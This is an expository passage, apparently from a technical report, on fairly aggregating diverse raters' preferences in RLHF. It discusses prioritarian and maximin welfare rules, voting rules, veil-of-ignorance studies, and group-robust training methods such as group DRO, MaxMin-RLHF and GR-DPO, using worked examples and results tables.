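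Relative priority has a practical advantage over the geometric mean for developers, because it makes the same choice wherever the satisfaction scale's zero is set. Developers still have to compare people to know who is worse off than whom. One objection is that a user's claim weakens when someone even worse off joins the population, although nothing in that user's own life has changed. A defender can answer that priority is about competing claims, and the newcomer has a stronger one.

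### From lives to replies

These theories all concern how well people's lives go or how institutions treat them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy defines prioritarianism in terms of lifetime well-being, and Rawls's difference principle concerns goods such as income and wealth. A rater who scores a reply 2 out of 10 may have an excellent life.

This difference changes what priority weighting recommends. Suppose user $i$ has lifetime well-being $w_i$, and a reply adds a tiny amount $c\,u_i$, where $u_i$ is the user's satisfaction with the reply. If $g$ is the function that gives priority to the worse off, then

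$$g(w_i + c\,u_i) \approx g(w_i) + c\,g'(w_i)\,u_i$$

The weight on a user's satisfaction, $g'(w_i)$, depends on how well the user's life is going and hardly at all on the reply. If minority and majority users have equally good lives, they get the same weight, and the rule selects A. If the minority's lifetime well-being is half the majority's and $\varepsilon = 2$, each minority user gets four times the weight of a majority user, and the rule selects B.

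Parfit's argument therefore supports extra weight for people who are badly off, such as the low-income students who need to hear about Pell Grants, but not directly for everyone who dislikes an answer. The best reply is that a developer has a particular responsibility for the service it provides. A school should not neglect some of its pupils because they have happy homes, and an assistant that fails the same people every day may eventually make their lives worse. This view is reasonable, but it rests on a claim about what providers owe their users, which Parfit's argument alone does not establish.

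A low score may also reflect something other than poor service. Harsanyi based his average on what people would want if they were well informed and thought carefully, and he excluded antisocial preferences such as malice, envy and sadism. This exclusion matters even more under maximin. Suppose three raters in 100 want the assistant to insult a religious group and score every civil reply at 0. They have 3% of the weight in the mean but could have all of it under maximin. Yet a developer who is allowed to discard malicious preferences may be tempted to call an unpopular minority malicious.

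### When dissent is noise and when it is a claim

Whether to give dissenters extra weight depends on why a developer consults raters at all. Steve Coyne, in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, distinguishes three roles. Raters may extend the developer's own judgment to cases that its staff have no time to consider, supply evidence about facts or public opinion, or hold authority to decide how the assistant should behave. Coyne recommends different roles for different questions, and these imply different ways to treat dissent:

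| Question | Recommended role | What an unusual answer may mean |
|---|---|---|
| Should the tone be excited or neutral? | Extend the developer's judgment | The rater misunderstood what the developer wants |
| Is this medication dose correct? | Supply evidence about a fact | The rater made a mistake or knows something others do not |
| Is it offensive to repeat offensive words from a song? | Supply evidence about public opinion | Opinion is divided, and the developer should measure how much |
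| Should the assistant say who won the 2020 US election? | Hold authority | The rater objects, and overruling the objection needs a justification |

On factual questions, majority voting can filter out error. If 11 raters judge independently and each has a 70% chance of being right, the majority is right 92% of the time. Maximin would be a poor choice because it could give all the weight to the raters who are wrong. When raters hold authority, however, the developer cannot dismiss a minority as noise. Coyne treats majority rule as a natural starting point but notes that it is easier to justify when people who lose one vote can win others, which a group that always disagrees with the majority about the assistant cannot expect to do.

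Coyne argues that raters acquire authority only if they are a random or representative sample of the public and the developer agrees to be bound by them. Many systems use raters differently. When OpenAI trained InstructGPT, an early assistant, its researchers stated that they were aligning the model to their own preferences, and they tended to reject applicants who agreed with them less than 75% of the time. Selecting raters for agreement makes sense if they only extend the developer's judgment, but it would undermine any claim that they speak for the public.

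### Making the rule explicit

If raters do have authority, someone must still choose how to combine their judgments. In *Social Choice for AI Alignment*, Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024) argue that developers should combine them in a separate, visible step instead of leaving this to the fitting of a reward model. In one proposal, several people rank the replies to each prompt, a voting rule combines their rankings, and the reward model learns from the result.

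The choice of voting rule can be decisive. In their example, 23 people rank options A, B and C, which are unrelated to our three replies:

| Voters | Ranking |
|---|---|
| 4 | A, B, C |
| 4 | A, C, B |
| 9 | B, C, A |
| 4 | C, A, B |
| 2 | C, B, A |

The Borda count selects C. Instant-runoff voting, which repeatedly eliminates the option with the fewest first-place votes, selects A. Ranked pairs, which prioritizes the largest majorities when majorities conflict, selects B. None of these rules can identify the worst-served voters from rankings alone.

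A second proposal can use the rules in this report. The developer trains a model to predict each person's rating of a reply from that person's characteristics. The developer then uses the model to predict ratings for a simulated population that represents everyone affected, and combines those ratings using the mean, maximin or another welfare function. This can correct for an unrepresentative pool of raters, but only if the predictions are accurate for the groups the pool leaves out.

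Conitzer and colleagues also ask whether some raters should count for more, perhaps because they have more experience. Giving some raters more weight would violate the symmetry requirement that power means satisfy, which voting theorists call anonymity. Extra weight for experts makes more sense when raters supply evidence than when they represent the public.

### What people choose behind a veil

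A developer could also ask people which rule they would choose. Weidinger, McKee and colleagues (2023) did so in five online studies, reported in *Using the Veil of Ignorance to align AI systems*. Each participant harvested trees in a group of four, whose fields ranged from sparse to dense, and expected a bonus for a larger harvest. Participants chose whether an AI assistant would help the most disadvantaged players or collect as many trees as possible by helping those with the densest fields. Some chose before learning which field they had, and the others afterwards.

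| Study | Participants | Design | Odds of choosing to help the disadvantaged, behind the veil relative to the control group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 239 | Written description of the task | 9.3 times as high |
| 2 | 890 | Larger repeat of study 1 | 2.6 times as high |
| 3 | 891 | Real-time game | 2.2 times as high |
| 4 | 253 | Participants knew that the other players were bots | 4.5 times as high |
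| 5 | 235 | Labels "Principle A" and "Principle B" replaced the descriptions | No significant difference |

The researchers then gave participants a new position and asked them to choose again. In study 2, some people who had chosen to help the disadvantaged now stood to gain by switching. Among them, 66% of those who had first chosen behind the veil kept their principle, compared with 30% of the control group. When the largest harvest no longer suited people who had chosen it, 29% of the veil group and 33% of the control group kept it.

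Participants' explanations suggest that fairness mattered more than caution. In study 1, whether people mentioned fairness accounted for 51% of the variation in choices behind the veil, while their attitudes to risk accounted for 6.5%. But they gave these explanations after choosing, so some may have been justifying choices made for other reasons. The null result in study 5 suggests that the wording of the principles matters. The effect in study 4 is puzzling, since bots don't need to be treated fairly.

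By contrast, Huang, Greene and Bazerman (2019), in *Veil-Of-Ignorance Reasoning Favors the Greater Good*, found across seven studies with 6,261 participants that reasoning behind a veil made people's later choices more utilitarian. The dilemmas included a medical decision, a policy for self-driving cars and a real donation to a more or less effective charity. When one option helps more people, someone who doesn't know which person they will be has a better chance of benefiting from that option. In the harvesting task, participants focused on unequal starting positions. The veil makes people more impartial, but the rule they then prefer seems to depend on the choice they face.

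Weidinger and colleagues offered participants only two principles, so they could not choose anything in between. In earlier experiments on distributing income, Norman Frohlich and his colleagues found support for a mixed rule that guarantees everyone a minimum and then maximizes the average. In the example with 100 users, setting the minimum at 4 rules out A and selects B.

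## Training for the worst-served group

With a KL penalty, ordinary RLHF would produce the maximin policy if each group's rewards had the right weight, but nobody knows those weights in advance. Maximin methods therefore adjust the weights during training, so that the group doing worst has the most influence on the next update. The idea comes from earlier research on classifiers and text prediction, which measured how well a model served a group by its errors on that group's data.

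### Reweighting groups during training

Group distributionally robust optimization (group DRO) minimizes the loss of the group with the highest loss. If $\ell_g(\theta)$ is the average loss on group $g$ of a model with parameters $\theta$, the objective is

$$\min_\theta \max_g \ell_g(\theta) \;=\; \min_\theta \max_q \sum_g q_g\, \ell_g(\theta)$$

where the weights $q_g$ are non-negative and add up to 1. The two sides are equal because the largest possible weighted average puts all its weight on the worst group.

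Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, alternate between two updates. They first multiply each group's weight by a factor that grows with its loss, then rescale the weights so that they add up to 1:

$$q_g \leftarrow \frac{q_g\, e^{\eta \ell_g}}{\sum_{h} q_{h}\, e^{\eta \ell_{h}}}$$

Here $\eta$ is the step size. They then take an ordinary training step in which each example's influence is multiplied by its group's weight.

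Suppose two groups start with equal weights of 0.5, their losses are 0.4 and 0.9, and $\eta = 1$. Multiplying the first weight by $e^{0.4}$ and the second by $e^{0.9}$ gives 0.75 and 1.23, and rescaling gives 0.38 and 0.62. If the losses stayed the same, the second group's weight would reach 0.73 after the second step and 0.99 after the tenth. Normally the model improves on the second group as its weight rises, and the weights stop changing when the losses are equal.

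Sagawa and colleagues tested the method on three tasks in which a shortcut works for most examples but fails for a small group. In one, a model had to tell waterbirds from landbirds in photographs. Most waterbirds appeared against water, and only 56 of the 4,795 training examples showed a waterbird on land, so a model could do well on average by using the background. The researchers also tried the simpler remedy of sampling every group equally often.

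| Task | Worst-group accuracy, ordinary training | Equal sampling | Group DRO | Average accuracy, ordinary training | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Type of bird | 63.7% | 88.0% | 91.4% | 97.0% | 93.5% |
| Hair colour of celebrities | 47.8% | 83.3% | 88.9% | 94.9% | 92.9% |
| Whether two sentences agree | 66.4% | 64.8% | 77.7% | 82.8% | 81.4% |

Equal sampling did nearly as well as group DRO on the photographs but worse than ordinary training on the sentences. Some groups are harder to learn than others, and group size does not indicate which ones.

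These gains depended on regularization, techniques that stop a model from fitting its training data too closely. A large network can fit every training example perfectly, which brings every group's training loss close to zero, so reweighting the losses achieves little. With default settings, group DRO scored 41.1% on the worst group of celebrity photographs, the same as ordinary training. A much stronger penalty on large parameters raised group DRO's score to 86.7%, while ordinary training with the same penalty scored 37.8%. For the sentences, the researchers got their gain by stopping training early.

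The same problem could arise when a developer fine-tunes a language model on a few hundred comparisons from a small group. If the model memorizes them, the group's training loss and weight both fall, even though the model still predicts the group's other choices badly. Sagawa and colleagues tried adding $C/\sqrt{n_g}$ to each group's loss, where $n_g$ is the number of examples from the group and $C$ is a constant the developer tunes. If one group has a hundredth as many examples as another, ten times as much is added to its loss. On the bird photographs, this raised worst-group accuracy from 84.6% to 90.5% but lowered the average from 96.6% to 93.7%.

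They also showed that there may be no fixed weights that work. In a constructed example with two data points, the best model's larger loss is 0.6, but minimizing any fixed weighted sum of the two losses gives a model whose larger loss is 1. The earlier result that the maximin policy matches RLHF with one set of weights avoids this problem by assuming that training can reach every probability distribution over replies.

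### Protecting groups that nobody has labelled

Group DRO requires a group label for each example. The earlier *Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization* (Hashimoto, Srivastava and colleagues, 2018) proposed a method that requires only a lower limit on the size of the smallest group. If a group makes up at least 20% of users, its average loss cannot be higher than the average loss of the 20% of users with the highest losses. A developer who reduces the losses of those worst-served users therefore limits the average loss of every group at least that large, without knowing who belongs to it.

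The method uses a related but more cautious bound. It minimizes

$$C\,\Big(\mathbb{E}\big[\max(\ell - \eta,\, 0)^2\big]\Big)^{1/2} + \eta$$

where $\ell$ is the loss on one example, $\eta$ is now a threshold, and $C$ is larger when the smallest group is smaller. Examples with losses below the threshold have no influence. With a threshold of 0.5, a loss of 0.9 contributes four times as much to the average as a loss of 0.7, because its excess is twice as large.

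Hashimoto and colleagues worried that minorities might disappear from the data. If a system serves a group badly, some members leave, and the next version has less data about the group and serves those who remain even worse. In one simulation, the system started with similar accuracy for two groups of equal size. Over 500 rounds of ordinary retraining, chance differences grew until one group had almost vanished from the data.

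The researchers then tested the method with 1,000 responses from crowd workers. Each worker copied ten tweets on a keyboard with automatic word suggestions, either in African-American English or in Standard American English. The workers rated their satisfaction from 1 to 5 and said whether they would keep using the system. The researchers used these answers to simulate how the user base would change over time. Compared with ordinary training, the method raised median satisfaction with the African-American English system from 3.7 to 4.0, and the share of users who stayed from 70% to 85%. Both figures fell slightly for Standard American English. The method can help real people, although the language model was very simple and the workers did not necessarily speak the dialect they copied.

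A high loss does not always mean that a group is badly served. If a few members of a well-served group have very high losses, the method may concentrate on them instead of on a minority whose members all have moderately high losses. Hashimoto and colleagues advise against using the method for decisions about loans, criminal justice or admissions, because the people it protects may not belong to the groups known to suffer discrimination.

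### MaxMin-RLHF

In *MaxMin-RLHF*, Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024) applied maximin to the whole RLHF process, from raters' comparisons to the trained policy. They assumed that the developer knows which comparisons came from the same rater but not which group the rater belongs to.

The method first clusters the raters by expectation-maximization. It assigns each rater to the reward model that gives the highest probability to that rater's choices taken together, refits the models, and repeats until the assignments stop changing.

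Assigning raters to clusters is much more reliable when each rater gives several answers. Suppose two reward models disagree about every pair, and a rater agrees with the first model 70% of the time. The chance of assigning that rater to the wrong cluster is 30% with one answer and about 10% with ten.

The method then trains the policy with PPO. At each step, it calculates each cluster's average reward under the current policy, minus the KL penalty, and updates the policy using only the reward model of the cluster with the lowest result. Comparing these results assumes that rewards are on the same scale across clusters, which fitting separate reward models does not ensure.

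In a small experiment with GPT-2, an early language model, 80% of simulated raters preferred positive film reviews and 20% preferred short ones. Pooled training produced positive but long reviews, while MaxMin-RLHF produced positive, short ones. This is an easy case because one review can satisfy both groups.

The main experiments used Tulu2-7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters. GPT-4 acted as the raters, with instructions to prefer a certain kind of reply. In one dataset, half the raters wanted replies that an elementary school student could understand, and the other half wanted replies that only a PhD student in the field could understand. The experiments compared MaxMin-RLHF with pooled training on different mixtures of these raters. GPT-4 also judged how often each trained model's replies were better than the original model's.

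| Training method and ratio of raters | Reward model's accuracy, elementary group | PhD group | Trained model's win rate, elementary group | PhD group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled, 1 to 1 | 66.8% | 70.4% | 56.0% | 52.0% |
| Pooled, 2 to 1 | 72.8% | 48.8% | 57.8% | 44.0% |
| Pooled, 6 to 1 | 72.4% | 45.2% | 54.8% | 48.0% |
| Pooled, 10 to 1 | 71.6% | 42.0% | 55.1% | 45.1% |
| MaxMin-RLHF | – | – | 57.5% | 60.0% |

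When the majority outnumbered the minority ten to one, the pooled reward model predicted the minority's choices less accurately than a coin toss would. A developer who tested the model on data with the same mixture would measure an overall accuracy of about 69% and might not notice how poorly it predicted the minority's choices.

The win rates are weaker evidence. The researchers used only 50 test prompts, so the standard error is about 7 points for each rate and about 10 for the difference between two independent rates. They also appear to have trained the maximin model on evenly divided raters. If so, the fair comparison is with pooled training at 1 to 1, which MaxMin-RLHF beats by 1.5 points for the elementary group and 8 for the PhD group. The other two datasets contrasted concise with informative replies and friendly with unfriendly ones. Across the three datasets, maximin was ahead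 for all six groups, by about 3 points on average. It may well have a small advantage, but 50 prompts are too few to establish one.

In these experiments, clustering put every rater in the right cluster after four rounds. But the simulated groups had opposite preferences, and every member of a group followed the same instruction. Real groups are harder to separate because their members often disagree with one another, as Ali and colleagues found.

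Chakraborty and colleagues also prove a lower limit on how far a pooled policy falls short of the best policy for a distinctive group, which they call an impossibility result. The limit rises as the group's share of the data shrinks. This explains why pooled training fails small groups, but it is not in itself an argument for maximin. If two groups have different best policies, any single policy, including the maximin one, falls short for at least one of them.

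### Group-robust DPO

Ramesh, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF*, combined DPO with group DRO. They call the general approach GRPO, an abbreviation that also stands for an unrelated algorithm, group relative policy optimization. The version based on DPO is GR-DPO. Its objective is

$$\min_\pi \max_g \; \mathbb{E}_{(x_g,\,y^+,\,y^-)\sim D_g}\Big[-\log \sigma\Big(\beta \log\frac{\pi(y^+ \mid x_g)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y^+ \mid x_g)} - \beta \log\frac{\pi(y^- \mid x_g)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y^- \mid x_g)}\Big)\Big]$$

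where $D_g$ is group $g$'s data, $y^+$ is the reply that the rater chose and $y^-$ is the other. The prompt $x_g$ includes the name of the group. The expression in square brackets is the usual DPO loss, which is low when the policy has raised the probability of the chosen reply relative to the rejected one.

The algorithm draws one comparison at a time and updates the weight of the group it came from, using the exponential formula above. It then takes a training step in proportion to the new weight. Comparisons from small groups turn up less often, so the algorithm multiplies their effect by $N/N_g$, the total number of comparisons divided by the number from the group. For a group with a tenth of the data, this multiplier is ten.

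Because the prompt names the group, the policy can give different groups different replies. In the example with 100 users, it could learn to give A to the majority and C to the minority, which leaves no conflict to settle. Ramesh and colleagues prove more generally that if the policy can take any form, maximizing the worst group's reward produces the same policy as ordinary training, because each group gets the best policy for its own rewards whatever its weight. The weights matter only because real models have limited capacity, data and training time. GR-DPO uses those resources to make the model about as good at predicting one group's choices as another's. The method is useful if the assistant knows each user's group, but it does not help a developer who must give everyone the same reply.

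Removing the group's name from the prompt would not turn GR-DPO into maximin over satisfaction. Suppose 95% of one group prefers the first of two replies and 55% of another prefers the second. The larger of the two groups' losses is smallest when the policy predicts that each reply is equally likely to win. The policy then gives the two replies in the same proportions as the reference policy did. It would do the same if the second group were almost unanimous, because the size of the groups' majorities makes no difference when they prefer different replies.

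Ramesh and colleagues first tested their method on 300 simulated comparisons from two groups. When the groups differed only in size, it did slightly better than weighting each comparison by the inverse of its group's size. Its advantage was larger when the groups also differed in how easy their preferences were to learn. They also tested a second version, GR-IPO, which replaces the DPO loss with a squared error so that unanimous comparisons do not push the policy to extremes. In some simulations, GR-IPO predicted the worst group's choices better than the version without reweighting but selected replies with lower true rewards for that group.

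They then used GR-IPO to fine-tune Gemma-2B, a 2-billion-parameter model, on survey answers from Nigeria, Egypt, India, China and Japan. Each prompt named a country, asked for its people's opinion on a question and listed the possible answers. The preferred reply was the country's most popular answer, and the rejected reply was another chosen at random. Averaged over five runs, GR-IPO reduced the highest loss among the countries, raised the lowest accuracy and narrowed the gap between countries.

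Egypt and Japan appear to be the two countries that gained weight during training. Before preference training began, the model predicted both countries' answers poorly. Japan had the most data of the five countries, with 712 questions compared with 309 for China, so giving more weight to groups with less data would have reduced Japan's weight.

The survey answers came from real people, but the task was to predict multiple-choice answers. Treating the most popular answer in a country as correct ignores everyone there who disagreed. Nobody from the five countries rated the trained model's replies. The MaxMin-RLHF experiments used open-ended replies, but the raters were simulated. Both studies used models far smaller than today's leading assistants.

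### Groups with little data

Maximin can put all the weight on the group whose preferences the developer knows least about. When Mukherjee and colleagues repeated the film review experiment with different proportions of raters, MaxMin-RLHF brought the minority group close to parity only when that group supplied at least about 20% of the data. Below that share, the minority's reward model was inaccurate, so the policy was trained on a poor estimate of what the group wanted.

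If everyone supplied the same number of comparisons, the minority in the example with 100 users would be right at this threshold. But 20% is not a general limit, because the error in a reward model fitted to one group depends on how many comparisons the group supplies, not on its share of the total. A developer can therefore reduce the error for a small group by collecting more comparisons from it, without giving it extra weight in the welfare rule.

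Where that is too expensive, Mukherjee and colleagues propose learning from what the groups have in common. In their method, SharedRep-RLHF, group $u$'s reward for a reply is

$$r_u(x,y) = \big\langle \phi(x,y),\, B w_u \big\rangle$$

where $\phi(x,y)$ is a long list of numbers that a language model uses to represent the prompt and reply. The matrix $B$ picks out a few shared traits, such as brevity or correctness, and $w_u$ lists how much the group cares about each. The method learns $B$ from everyone's comparisons, so a small group's own data only has to determine a few weights. MaxMin-RLHF is the special case in which the groups share nothing.

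The researchers tested this on film reviews and school mathematics problems, again with simulated groups. For film reviews, the majority wanted brevity, and the minority cared mainly about positive sentiment but also about brevity. For mathematics, both groups gave correctness a weight of 20%. The majority gave the other 80% to brevity, and the minority gave it to detailed explanations. GPT-2 wrote the film reviews, and a model with 1.5 billion parameters answered the mathematics problems.

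| Minority's share of the data | Minority's score on film reviews, MaxMin-RLHF | SharedRep-RLHF | Minority's score on mathematics, MaxMin-RLHF | SharedRep-RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.590 | 0.687 | 0.239 | 0.310 |
| 5% | 0.628 | 0.690 | 0.137 | 0.288 |
| 10% | 0.647 | 0.706 | 0.194 | 0.293 |
| 15% | – | – | 0.317 | 0.277 |
| 20% | 0.673 | 0.725 | 0.296 | 0.270 |

A maximin policy trained on the groups' true scores, which a real developer would not have, reached 0.808 on film reviews and 0.415 on mathematics. On film reviews, SharedRep-RLHF came closer to this result than MaxMin-RLHF did at every minority share of the data tested. On mathematics, it more than doubled the minority's score when the minority supplied 5% of the data, but it did worse than MaxMin-RLHF at 15% and 20%.

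One explanation is that shared traits help most when a group has little data of its own. With more data, the shared traits may keep the group's reward model too close to the majority's, especially when the groups want such different things. SharedRep-RLHF's score on mathematics did not improve as the minority's share rose from 1% to 20%. Chance may also have played a large part, since MaxMin-RLHF scored higher when the minority supplied 1% of the data than when it supplied 5%.

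Mukherjee and colleagues state a bound in which each group's error depends only on the total number of comparisons. This bound cannot hold for every group, because if a group supplied no comparisons, the data would not determine its weights $w_u$, however much the developer knew about the other groups. Sharing reduces how much data a small group must provide, but the group must still provide some.

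### Groups that answer at random

Even a perfect model has a loss of 0.693 on a group whose raters choose at random, and group DRO gives that group more weight because its loss is high. Suppose another group's loss is 0.40 and could fall to 0.20 with more training. With a step size of 1, the ratio of the random group's weight to the other's grows by a factor of 1.34 at every step. After 20 steps, the ratio is about 350 times as large as it was at the start, and the model has almost stopped learning from the group it could serve better.

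A developer can correct this by subtracting each group's best achievable loss, $\ell_g^*$, and minimizing the largest excess:

$$\min_\theta \max_g \big[\ell_g(\theta) - \ell_g^*\big]$$

This applies Agarwal and Zhang's regret rule to prediction errors. The random group's excess error is now zero and the other group's is 0.20, so the weight moves to the group that can still improve.

The correction works less well if the model cannot distinguish the groups. Suppose raters in one group pick the first of two replies 95% of the time, raters in the other pick at random, and one reward model has to predict the same probability for both. Predicting 95% gives the random group a loss of 1.52, because half its answers contradict a confident prediction. Group DRO therefore moves the prediction to 50%, where the random group has all the weight and the model learns nothing from the other group. Minimizing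 the largest excess loss moves the prediction to 75%, which is better, but the random group still has 44% of the weight.

Estimating $\ell_g^*$ is also difficult for the groups that most need protection. The obvious method is to fit a model to one group's data and measure its loss on held-out comparisons, but for a small group that model may be poor. Suppose the best possible loss is 0.30, the group's own model achieves 0.60, and the shared model achieves 0.55. The estimated excess is then −0.05, so training neglects a group whose loss could fall by 0.25.

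Asking some raters the same question twice gives a more direct estimate. Raters who choose at random will contradict themselves about half the time, while members of two opposing factions will mostly give the same answer both times.

In MaxMin-RLHF, the reward model for a cluster of random raters gives nearly the same score to every reply. If that score is lower than every other cluster's, no change in the replies can raise it, so the update can only pull the policy back toward the reference policy, which reduces the KL penalty.

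The method of Hashimoto and colleagues cannot subtract a separate loss for each group because it has no group labels. They warn that an adversary could create high-loss examples that look like a minority group, and that noisy data makes their guarantee much weaker. Statisticians often protect a model from bad data by discarding the examples that fit worst, but those examples may come from the people the method is meant to protect.

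### Updating for one group at a time

MaxMin-RLHF gives all the weight to one cluster at each step, which makes it sensitive to errors in estimating which cluster is worst off. Suppose two clusters have average rewards of 5.0 and 5.1, and each estimate from a small sample of replies has a standard error of 0.5. The method would choose the wrong cluster about 44% of the time. Sagawa and colleagues saw instability in an earlier version of group DRO that picked the worst group at each step, and they consider gradual weight updates important for stable training.

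Using one cluster at a time also ignores what the developer knows about the others. An update based only on the minority's rewards cannot favour a reply worth 7 to the majority and 5 to the minority over C, which is worth 5 to both. If the majority has even 10% of the weight, that reply scores 5.2 and C scores 5, so training favours the better reply.

Gradual weights take little extra computation, because MaxMin-RLHF already scores replies with every cluster's reward model to find the lowest score. To use the exponential formula with rewards, the developer reverses the sign in it, so that a lower reward gives a higher weight. The weights can become very small but never reach zero, so every group keeps some influence on the policy.

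## Training with partial priority for the worse served

A compromise between the mean and maximin gives a badly served group extra weight, but not all the weight. Priority-weighted rules do this with a curve on which each further point of satisfaction adds less to welfare than the last. The curve complicates training because, as with maximin, the best policy depends on whether the developer applies the rule to each reply or to each group's average satisfaction over many replies.

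### Each reply or each group's average

Suppose the two groups in our example count equally, the rule is the geometric mean, and reply B is unavailable. The assistant can give A, C, or reply D, which is worth 2 to the majority and 9 to the minority.

| Policy | Average satisfaction (majority, minority) | Average of the replies' geometric means | Geometric mean of the groups' averages |
|---|---|---|---|
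| Always C | 5, 5 | 5.00 | 5.00 |
| A half the time, D half the time | 5.5, 5.5 | 4.24 | 5.50 |

C ranks higher if the developer applies the rule to each reply, but the mixture ranks higher if the developer applies it to the groups' averages. The same can happen with a policy that isn't random, such as one that always answers one prompt with A and another, equally common prompt with D.

The first version is easy to train because each reply gets a single score (4.24 for A and D, 5 for C), which ordinary RLHF can maximize. In the second version, the value of a reply such as D depends on how often the policy already gives A, because the weight of a group's gains depends on that group's current average. Under the geometric mean, a point for the minority counts 4.5 times as much as a point for the majority when the policy always gives A, but the two count equally when the policy gives A and D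 equally often. Training therefore has to keep updating the weights as the policy changes.

### A fixed curve for each reply

Park and colleagues apply the curve to each reply. They estimate every rater's reward model, combine the rewards with the logarithmic rule described earlier, and train one policy on the result. The developer fixes the parameter $\alpha$ in advance. In the example with 100 users, the rule selects A when $\alpha$ is between 0 and about −0.13, B when it is between about −0.13 and about −1.6, and C when it is lower.

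Under this rule, priority depends on the gap between two people's scores. With $\alpha = -0.5$, a user who is 4 points less satisfied than another gets about 7.4 times the weight ($e^{2}$), whether their scores are 4 and 8 or 2 and 6. Under a power mean, priority depends on the ratio of the scores, so the weights would differ more for the second pair.

Park and colleagues also describe a version without reward models, in which raters divide 100% among several answers. Suppose one rater gives three answers 70%, 25% and 5%, and another gives them 5%, 25% and 70%. Averaging these figures gives the second answer 25%. The geometric mean gives it 40% and the harmonic mean 57%, after rescaling so that the three answers' shares total 100%. The developer then samples preferred answers in the combined proportions and trains on them with DPO.

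### Nash welfare with cautious estimates

Zhong and colleagues average over prompts for each party, then take the geometric mean, or Nash welfare, of those averages. In their main analysis, they consider only policies that always give the same reply to the same prompt.

The method first estimates all the parties' rewards together, using traits they share, and finds a plausible range for each party's rewards. It then scores every policy by the lowest Nash welfare consistent with those ranges and selects the one with the highest score. Suppose two replies are both worth 8 to the majority. To the minority, the first is worth an estimated 4 ± 0.5 and the second an estimated 6 ± 4. The first reply scores higher, at $\sqrt{8 \times 3.5} = 5.3$ compared with $\sqrt{8 \times 2} = 4$, even though the second has the higher estimate.

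This caution prevents training from exploiting errors in the reward models. But it can also steer the assistant away from replies that would serve a small group well, only because few of its members have judged similar replies. The obvious remedy is to collect more comparisons from that group.

Zhong and colleagues prove that, apart from a constant factor, the loss of Nash welfare is at most

$$C^*\sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\Big(r^2 + \frac{d\,r^2\log d}{M} + \log\frac{M}{\delta}\Big)}$$

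with probability $1-\delta$. Here $n$ is the number of comparisons from each party, $M$ is the number of parties, $d$ is the number of features that describe a reply, and $r$ is the number of shared traits. $C^*$ is larger when the comparisons poorly cover the replies that the best policy would give. More parties make the middle term smaller, but the first term shrinks only if each party supplies more data. The theorem also requires $n$ to be much larger than $d$, a demanding condition when a language model describes each reply with thousands of numbers.

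The constant that Zhong and colleagues add to keep rewards positive also weakens the priority. At B, a minority user's gain counts twice as much as a majority user's, but adding 10 to every score reduces this to 1.3 times as much. A developer who picks a large constant to be safe will therefore end up close to the mean rule.

### Turning the curve into weighted sums

In *Projection Optimization*, Xiong and Singh (2025) replace the curved problem with a series of ordinary weighted sums. They first define the power mean as a score for each reply, but their reformulation applies it to average rewards. These are different objectives, as the example with A, C and D showed.

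The developer chooses a target level of welfare, $c$. The target set contains every combination of group averages that reaches this level. The developer then trains the policy to bring its averages as close to this set as possible. The direction from the current averages to the nearest point in the set determines the weights for the next round.

For example, suppose the target is a geometric mean of 6, the groups count equally, and there is no KL penalty. If the policy always gives A, its averages are 9 for the majority and 2 for the minority, and the nearest point in the target set is about 9.7 and 3.7. The minority's average has further to rise, so the minority gets 72% of the weight. B is the best of the three replies under those weights. Once the policy always gives B, the minority's weight falls to 65%, but B is still the best reply, so the policy stops changing. It remains short of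 the target, which no policy using only A, B and C can reach.

If training uses a KL penalty and $\pi_g$ is the best policy for group $g$ alone, the best policy for a weighted sum with weights $w_g$ gives each reply a probability proportional to $\prod_g \pi_g(y \mid x)^{w_g}$. A developer who has trained one policy per group can therefore change the weights, or the strength of priority, with almost no further training. However, each reply takes more computation, because the assistant has to run every group's model to write it.

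### Training against a bounded adversary

*Which Preferences to Train On?* (Lee, Cho and Park, 2026) considers users who want different balances between objectives such as helpfulness and harmlessness. Its method, MAESTRO, trains one model that is given the desired balance in the prompt, for example "80% harmless, 20% helpful". The developer must decide how often each balance appears in training.

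A lemma in the paper shows how averaging can abandon a small region of preferences. Suppose a fraction $q$ of the balances is hard to serve, and one policy scores $\Delta$ higher than another on the rest but $\Delta$ lower on the hard ones. Its average is higher by

$$(1-q)\Delta - q\Delta = (1-2q)\Delta$$

so averaging prefers it whenever $q$ is below one half. If the hard region makes up 10% of the total, a 1-point gain elsewhere outweighs a 1-point loss there. By the same arithmetic, it would outweigh any loss of less than 9 points.

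MAESTRO counters this with an adversary that shifts training toward the balances the model currently serves worst. The adversary controls a Dirichlet distribution, a standard way to draw random weights that add up to 1, and limits on its parameters stop it from putting all the probability on a single balance. Training therefore covers a group of similar hard cases instead of jumping from one worst case to the next. With two objectives and the limits in the paper, the adversary's result is at most about $0.14L$ above the true worst case, where $L$ is the fastest rate at which the model's score can change with the balance. These limits keep the method fairly close to maximin, and tighter limits on concentration would let it move further away.

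In tests with Llama-2-7B on harmlessness and helpfulness, the method scored 0.76 for the worst-served balance, compared with 0.41 for the best competing method. For humour and helpfulness, the scores were 1.08 and 0.67. On a summarization task, where the two objectives hardly conflicted, three competing methods had better worst-case scores.

The lemma also applies to groups of raters. However, the experiments do not show how to choose one reply for everyone, because MAESTRO resolves much of the conflict by giving different replies to users who state different preferences.

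### APPA

Srewa, Zhao and Elmalaki (2026), in *APPA*, adjust the weights of groups according to how well training has served them so far. The method is federated, which means that each group keeps its own preference data and sends the developer only its rewards for the model's replies. APPA maintains a running average $h_g$ of each group's reward, on a scale from 0 to 1, and uses it to set the group's weight:

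$$h_g \leftarrow 0.8\,h_g + 0.2\,\bar r_g, \qquad w_g = \frac{e^{(1-h_g)/0.1}}{\sum_k e^{(1-h_k)/0.1}}$$

Here $\bar r_g$ is the group's average reward in the latest batch. If two groups have running averages of 0.8 and 0.7, their weights in the next batch are 0.27 and 0.73. With $N$ groups, the reward for reply $y$ is then

$$R(y) = \log\Big(\frac{1}{N}\sum_g e^{w_g r_g(y)}\Big)$$

APPA switches to a plain average when the groups' rewards are nearly equal, which it defines as a fairness index of 0.99. The index is the average over questions of $1/(1+v^2)$, where $v$ is the standard deviation of the groups' rewards divided by their mean.

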